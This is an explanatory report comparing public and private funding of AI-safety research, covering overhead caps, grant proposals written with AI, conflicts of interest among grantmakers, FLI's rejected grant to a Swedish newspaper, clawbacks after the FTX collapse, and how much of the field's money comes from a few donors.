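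States, universities and medical associations sued. A federal judge in Boston permanently blocked the cap in April 2025, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in January 2026. One reason was that Congress had for years forbidden NIH to change how it pays these costs. NSF's own 15 per cent policy also failed in court.

NIH had defended its cap on overhead payments by pointing out that private foundations often pay 15 per cent or less and universities still accept their money. Universities would rather have such a grant than no grant, but that doesn't mean 15 per cent covers the cost of the buildings, libraries and administrators that the researchers use. A university can take a few grants at the lower rate if the government pays most of its shared costs, but it would have to find the money elsewhere if every funder paid that rate.

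Some of the overhead FLI avoided was a real saving, because a philosopher needs less equipment and space than a biologist, but FLI passed some of the cost on to others.

### Proposals written with AI

AI has made it much easier to write a plausible proposal. In July 2025 NIH announced a limit of six applications a year for each principal investigator, after one investigator submitted more than 40 in a single round. It also said it would not consider proposals substantially written by AI. NSF is more permissive. Since December 2023 it has encouraged applicants to say how they used generative AI, but it bars reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools it has not approved.

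A limit on the number of applications is easier to enforce than a rule about authorship, because reviewers cannot reliably tell who or what wrote a paragraph. It also addresses the main practical problem, which is that reviewers do not gain time when more applications arrive.

The short applications that private funders like are especially easy to generate with AI. A one-page summary once showed at least that the applicant could explain the idea clearly, but it is now weaker evidence of that. Funders may respond by relying more on interviews, references and past work, as the Long-Term Future Fund's managers already did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators also keep its recommenders from receiving too many applications. Both methods favour people whom the funder or its advisers know, so AI-written proposals may hurt capable strangers who used to have a chance with a good written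 application.

### The programmes side by side

The table uses NSF as the example of a public agency. Times run from the application deadline where there was one.

| Programme | Eligibility | Judges | Rule for combining judgements | Success rate | Time to decision | Indirect costs | Feedback | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF project grant | US universities and some nonprofits | 3–10 outside reviewers, then staff | Officer weighs reviews and the wider portfolio | 19–28% | Target of 6 months | Negotiated; 60–70% of direct costs at top universities | All reviews, without names | Winners, sums and summaries |
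| 2010 Challenge | Institute's own list; larger donors could discuss new projects | Donors | Gifts added up until they met a budget | Unknown | Unknown; campaign lasted under 3 months | None in the sample budget | Unknown | Proposals and budgets, later removed |
| FLI, 2015 | Anyone; finalists needed a host | Outside reviewers, then a panel | Panel ranked proposals and adjusted budgets | 12% | 4 months | Limit of 15% | Little after round one; unknown after round two | Winners and sums; first-round reviewers secret |
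| Open Philanthropy's MIRI review, 2016 | MIRI only | 4 advisers, 8 outside reviewers and staff | Discussion, then staff judgement | Not applicable | Unknown | No separate limit; general support | Reviews, without names | Grant, reasons and many review excerpts |
| S-process | Organisations and hosted projects, usually with a speculator's support | Usually 6 recommenders, then the donor | Simulated recommenders take turns | Unknown | 6–8 months per round | Unknown | Unknown | Recipients, sums and source of support |

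Most of the unknown cells are for private funders. NSF has to report to Congress and the public, and it counts its proposals every year. A private funder can choose what to publish, which makes it harder to check claims that its method is more efficient.

### Which claims have evidence

Private funders have funded people whom NSF's rules exclude, such as researchers without an institution. FLI's limit on overhead also left more of each grant for research, though it may have cost the universities money.

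The evidence on speed is mixed. FLI decided in four months, but a full S-process round takes at least as long as NSF's target. Speculation grants can arrive within a week, which is faster than any public programme described here. Among the public programmes, the Australian health scheme took less than two months, and Britain's AI Security Institute planned to take less than three.

HHMI's record is good, though not conclusive, evidence that long, flexible funding helps strong researchers do original work. It would equally support a government agency that offered the same terms, but not FLI's small yearly instalments, which gave researchers less security than many government grants.

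The evidence that private funders are more open to new ideas is incomplete. Conventional evaluators do seem to mark down very novel proposals, and private donors did pay for work on Friendly AI when public agencies contributed little. But those donors may have either recognised a neglected problem or shared an unusual enthusiasm. Their success in starting a field also does not show how many good ideas they rejected.

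There is also no good evidence that private funders choose better projects from the same applications. The estimates of counterfactual impact come mainly from the funders, and no programme in the table has published a test in which two separate groups of judges assessed the same proposals. FLI spent less than $60,000 on reviewing in 2015, so a second set of reviewers would have cost it less than 1 per cent of the money it awarded. Finding another 16 people who understood the subject and had not applied would have been harder than paying them.

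## Conflicts of interest, vetting and dependence on a few donors

In 2015, most of the people who could judge a proposal on AI safety knew the applicants. Funders hired many of their staff from the same small community, so an applicant might be a judge's friend, former colleague or housemate. The community also depended on a handful of donors, and when one of them went bankrupt in 2022, some recipients had to give money back.

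### Ties between judges and applicants

When Open Philanthropy added money to FLI's competition in 2015, it still shared staff with GiveWell. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, among others:

- Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decisions about the grant.
- Five applicants had past or present positions at FHI. Beckstead had worked there and was still a research associate.
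- Two proposals came from MIRI. Its former executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, was by then a GiveWell research analyst, and its current one, Nate Soares, shared a house with two other analysts.
- Two proposals came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Beckstead was a trustee.
- One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several of its staff.

FLI's panel ranked the proposals, which limited how much Open Philanthropy's staff could have favored their friends. But Open Philanthropy's representatives at the panel's meeting focused on the proposals whose success depended on the size of its grant. Open Philanthropy listed its staff's ties but did not say whether anyone had recused themselves.

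Federal agencies have stricter rules. NIH normally bars scientists from reviewing an application if they, a close relative or a recent professional associate could gain financially from it. NSF asks reviewers to report whether an applicant is, for example, a past supervisor, recent co-author or close friend, and its staff decide whether the tie disqualifies the reviewer. Under rules like these, Beckstead would normally have had to stay out of any decision on the Centre for Effective Altruism's proposals. The shared house would have mattered only if the two analysts had a say in the grant.

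Strict recusal is easier for NIH, which can choose reviewers from thousands of biologists. In 2015, someone who understood MIRI's research well had probably worked there, visited, or argued with its staff.

Personal knowledge can also count against an applicant. A former colleague may know that the applicant rarely finishes papers, which a CV would not show. But judges have such information only about people they know, so a stranger with an equally good proposal looks riskier. Insiders can therefore have an advantage even if every judge is honest.

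In its later conflict of interest policy, Open Philanthropy still argued that connections give its staff useful context, but it no longer relied on disclosure alone. Staff who investigate grants must list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team decides how to handle serious conflicts. The investigator may only have to tell the people who approve the grant, may need an independent reviewer to assess the grant, or may have to withdraw.

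The decision depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, so the remedy may be weakest in the smallest specialities, where ties are closest. NIH can similarly waive its rule when it has no other practical way to get expert advice.

The Long-Term Future Fund also found its host charity's general conflict of interest policy too narrow, so its managers drafted a supplement, *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*. The draft's writer was unsure even of its basic approach and asked readers for their opinions.

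The S-process has a firmer rule on conflicts of interest. In 2021 the recommenders declared their conflicts and voted on them as a group. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant, but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not recommend funding for that applicant. This does little harm to a good applicant's chances, because support from one other recommender may be enough. The recommenders named by the Survival and Flourishing Fund for 2025 include Soares and Malo Bourgon, who both held senior posts at MIRI. They served on the Main Track, and nearly all of MIRI's money that year came from the Freedom Track.

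The rule can't stop recommenders from being generous to a fellow judge's organisation out of friendship or in the hope of similar treatment later. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, since some recommenders stay anonymous. Recommenders can, however, publicly object to a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) marks a $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute with two asterisks, which mean that more than one recommender objected.

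### FLI's offer to a Swedish foundation

In August 2022 FLI told the Nya Dagbladet Foundation, which was about to register in Sweden, that it intended to give the foundation $100,000. The foundation's board consisted of senior editors of Nya Dagbladet, an online newspaper. Expo, a Swedish foundation that investigates racism, calls the newspaper pro-Nazi. The newspaper's editor-in-chief had cast doubt on the Holocaust in a 2020 editorial. Before the 2022 Swedish election, another editor urged readers to vote for a violent neo-Nazi group.

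FLI stated its intention to make a grant in a letter signed by its president, Max Tegmark, and the Nya Dagbladet Foundation used the letter before it received any money. A county official doubted that the foundation's initial funds of about $9,500 would make it viable. The foundation's chairman replied that an American foundation had approved $100,000. The county refused to count money that had not arrived, but registered the foundation in October after asking it to revise its stated purpose.

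FLI rejected the proposal in November. When Expo asked about it in mid-December, Tegmark replied that FLI had "not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia". Expo then showed him the letter, and he stopped answering. FLI's lawyers later confirmed that it had paid nothing and did not plan to. Expo published its article on 13 January 2023.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) came five days later. It explains that FLI first vets a proposal, decides whether it intends to make a grant and tells the applicant. FLI then investigates the applicant further, sends a binding agreement and pays. The Swedish proposal failed during that further investigation, so FLI said its due diligence had worked, but later than it should have. It also said its leaders had been slow to answer questions partly because Tegmark's mother had died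 on the day Expo first wrote.

Some critics were not satisfied, because the letter said that FLI "has approved a grant" and would pay promptly once the foundation had registered. They argued that either the letter or the later denial must be false. FLI argues that a letter of intent does not bind it. That is a fair reason for not paying, but it does not make the denial accurate. A promise from a well-known institute has value to an applicant even if the institute can withdraw it.

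FLI said it had at first classified the newspaper as right of centre and critical of the establishment. It said that the website and the proposal played down the extremism, and that people now use labels such as "far right" too loosely for it to have taken them at face value. The Swedish press authority gave the newspaper about $30,000 in 2021, so another institution had also approved it for funding. But when FLI later searched, it found the newspaper endorsing "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. Tegmark is Swedish, so language should not have prevented an earlier search.

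Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for the newspaper. FLI said that he was never paid and that the proposal asked for no money for him. A rule limited to financial interests would therefore not have covered this family connection, even though it might have made the newspaper seem more trustworthy. Shapiro would not tell Expo whether he had been involved in the newspaper's contacts with FLI. Tegmark was one of three people on FLI's grants team, and an independent reviewer might have been more sceptical.

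Some of the early criticism also went too far. Within hours of Expo's article, the head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism demanded an explanation on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. He apologised for his haste after reading a longer statement from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), but still found it worrying that the proposal had got so far. Another commenter defended the criticism of FLI's first statement, which had been very defensive, and thought the criticism had improved the second.

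FLI promised more internal review, and external review where appropriate. It also said it would ask organisations it did not know well for more information about their staff and history before taking a proposal further, except in obvious cases such as major universities. FLI now says on its *Grantmaking work* page that it will not fund anyone who engages in or incites violence, threats or harassment.

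Such checks are less useful when the funder already knows the applicant. On 3 October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth, three days after announcing the round's results. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the fund said it had since learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found objectionable and contrary to its values. It had recommended $258,000 for his research a year earlier. The new round's speculation grant had already gone out, which is a risk of paying before the full review.

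In 2026, the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund did not carry out some of the evaluators' recommendations. The company's chief executive admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company now asks nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on grants that might do more harm than good. It has named four of them, including the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. These three are also on the fund's list of recommended recipients for 2026, so the new check could create conflicts of interest of its own.

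### The FTX Future Fund

Even a well-chosen grant can fail if the donor loses their money. The FTX Future Fund relied on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to EA Forum's *Future Fund*, the fund started in February 2022 and planned to distribute at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, by the end of the year. Beckstead, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI and FHI, ran the fund with four colleagues.

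The FTX Future Fund (2022) wanted to make "bold and decisive tests" of new ways to give money away. It held an open call for applications and also tried regranting, in which it gave other people budgets to spend at their discretion. It began with 21 part-time regrantors, who each typically had between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend within about six months. The fund reasoned that a large funder doesn't always know about the best opportunities, so a varied group of people might find projects its own staff would miss. Regranting gave applicants more people to approach for funding, but all the budgets still depended on one business.

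By June the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, an average of about $500,000 each, according to Reuters figures cited in The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. The EA Forum puts the fund's grants at around $100 million. This figure may be lower because it leaves out investments.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the fund shut down. People who were expecting money did not receive it. Those who had already received it might have to return it, because the managers of a bankrupt American company's estate can try to recover gifts the company made before it failed and use them to pay creditors. Some recipients also doubted that they could ethically keep money that might belong to FTX's customers.

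The largest documented repayment came from Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then included the Centre for Effective Altruism. In December 2023 it agreed to return $26,786,503, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. It also announced plans, in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, to turn its projects into separate organisations, partly to make effective altruism less centralised.

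Charities could still face claims for FTX money they had already passed on. GiveWell received $1.5 million of FTX money through another charity and directed it to its recommended charities in May 2022, six months before FTX collapsed. The FTX estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, less their legal and administrative costs. In May 2024, GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds so that the estate would not pursue the charities that had received the grants.

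FTX's estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a discussion of an official investigation into the bankruptcy. Some people with grants below $50,000 also received letters asking for the money back. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, and by then some recipients had spent two years not knowing whether they could keep the money. *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* says that recipients should be safe if the estate had not filed a complaint against them and they had not agreed to extend the deadline.

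Recipients could hardly have audited FTX, and professional investors with far more resources also failed to see what was wrong. But people who depend on a donor have a reason to keep quiet about any doubts they have. In the forum discussion about FLI, a MIRI staff member thought it would have been healthier if people at effective altruist organisations had spoken openly about Bankman-Fried. Another commenter called this naive, arguing that nobody expecting millions of dollars from a donor would criticise him under their own name.

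### How much comes from the largest donors

These estimates for AI safety, which come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* of November 2026, leave out most government and company money.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | No |
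| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100 million | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Yes |
| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million | Four of the six |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 72 per cent of the money in 2025 and will provide about 54 per cent in 2026. Both shares are rough. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, so its share of the money for AI alone is probably lower. But the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November, and if it gave none of its $250 million, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share would be 62 per cent.

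The funders in the table are also less independent than they appear. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Moskovitz also provided nearly half the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, has a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving, so the table counts some money twice.

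The other funders together expect to give more than five times as much in 2026 as in 2025. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, and in September the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. But Coefficient Giving still accounts for nearly half of the growth. Earlier in 2026, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly converted donors. The field could probably absorb the loss of the OpenAI Foundation's money, which is about an eighth of the total, but losing Coefficient Giving would remove more than half.

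Coefficient Giving itself wants more funders. It says in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that Good Ventures is not well placed to support some areas and organisations, and estimates that it can therefore offer other donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants in AI safety. The estimate also helps Coefficient Giving recruit clients for its advice, but its admission that one donor cannot suitably support everything is hard to dismiss.

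Some of the new funders also have conflicts of interest. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so research or regulation that hurt the company could reduce the foundation's wealth. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving said it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so they do not profit from policies they help to promote.

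Most of this money is also hard to get through an unsolicited application. The funders that accept general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8 per cent of the total. Coefficient Giving has open calls for some kinds of work, but it usually finds projects through its own research.

### Who sits on the grantmaking teams

Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of about 75 full-time staff working on AI safety, more than the other 12 funders combined. Some of the smaller funders also share judges, so an applicant rejected by one may be assessed by the same person at another. Soares and Mowshowitz recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and are now evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons.

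In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued that the backgrounds of funders' staff affect what they fund. He counted about three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. At five large funders, he counted four people with an academic style of work for every political advocate, and nobody who had made grants for a conventional foundation. He thought such teams found research easier to appreciate and were often friendly with the researchers. He wrote that the field already had a dozen good policy proposals but too few people to turn them into bills and persuade legislators.

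His remedy was a written scoring system. He had previously helped about 30 American counties award money for homelessness services, using points for specific results. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. The scores were public. Funders could overrule them but would have to explain why.

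One grantmaker replied that applicants might do useless things to earn points, such as arranging hundreds of meetings with congressional staff. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said the fund had no universal criteria because its managers deliberately had different principles. Open Philanthropy said that money for lobbying groups was especially scarce, partly because donations to them receive less favourable tax treatment. It had decided not to fund the centre after comparing it with other advocacy groups, and it doubted the centre's political skill.

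The critic had an interest in the matter, since Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund had all turned his group down. His staff counts do not show that the teams' backgrounds caused their choices, because a funder that already preferred research would also hire researchers. The imbalance also varies between funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $288,000 for his group in 2024, and nearly $1.5 million in 2026 for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI.

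A scoring system would at least show applicants how a funder weighs research against advocacy, and it might make the judges more consistent. But nobody knows how many meetings with legislators it takes to make a catastrophe less likely, whereas a county can count apartments within a year. The people who set the points would therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and for now most of them would be researchers.
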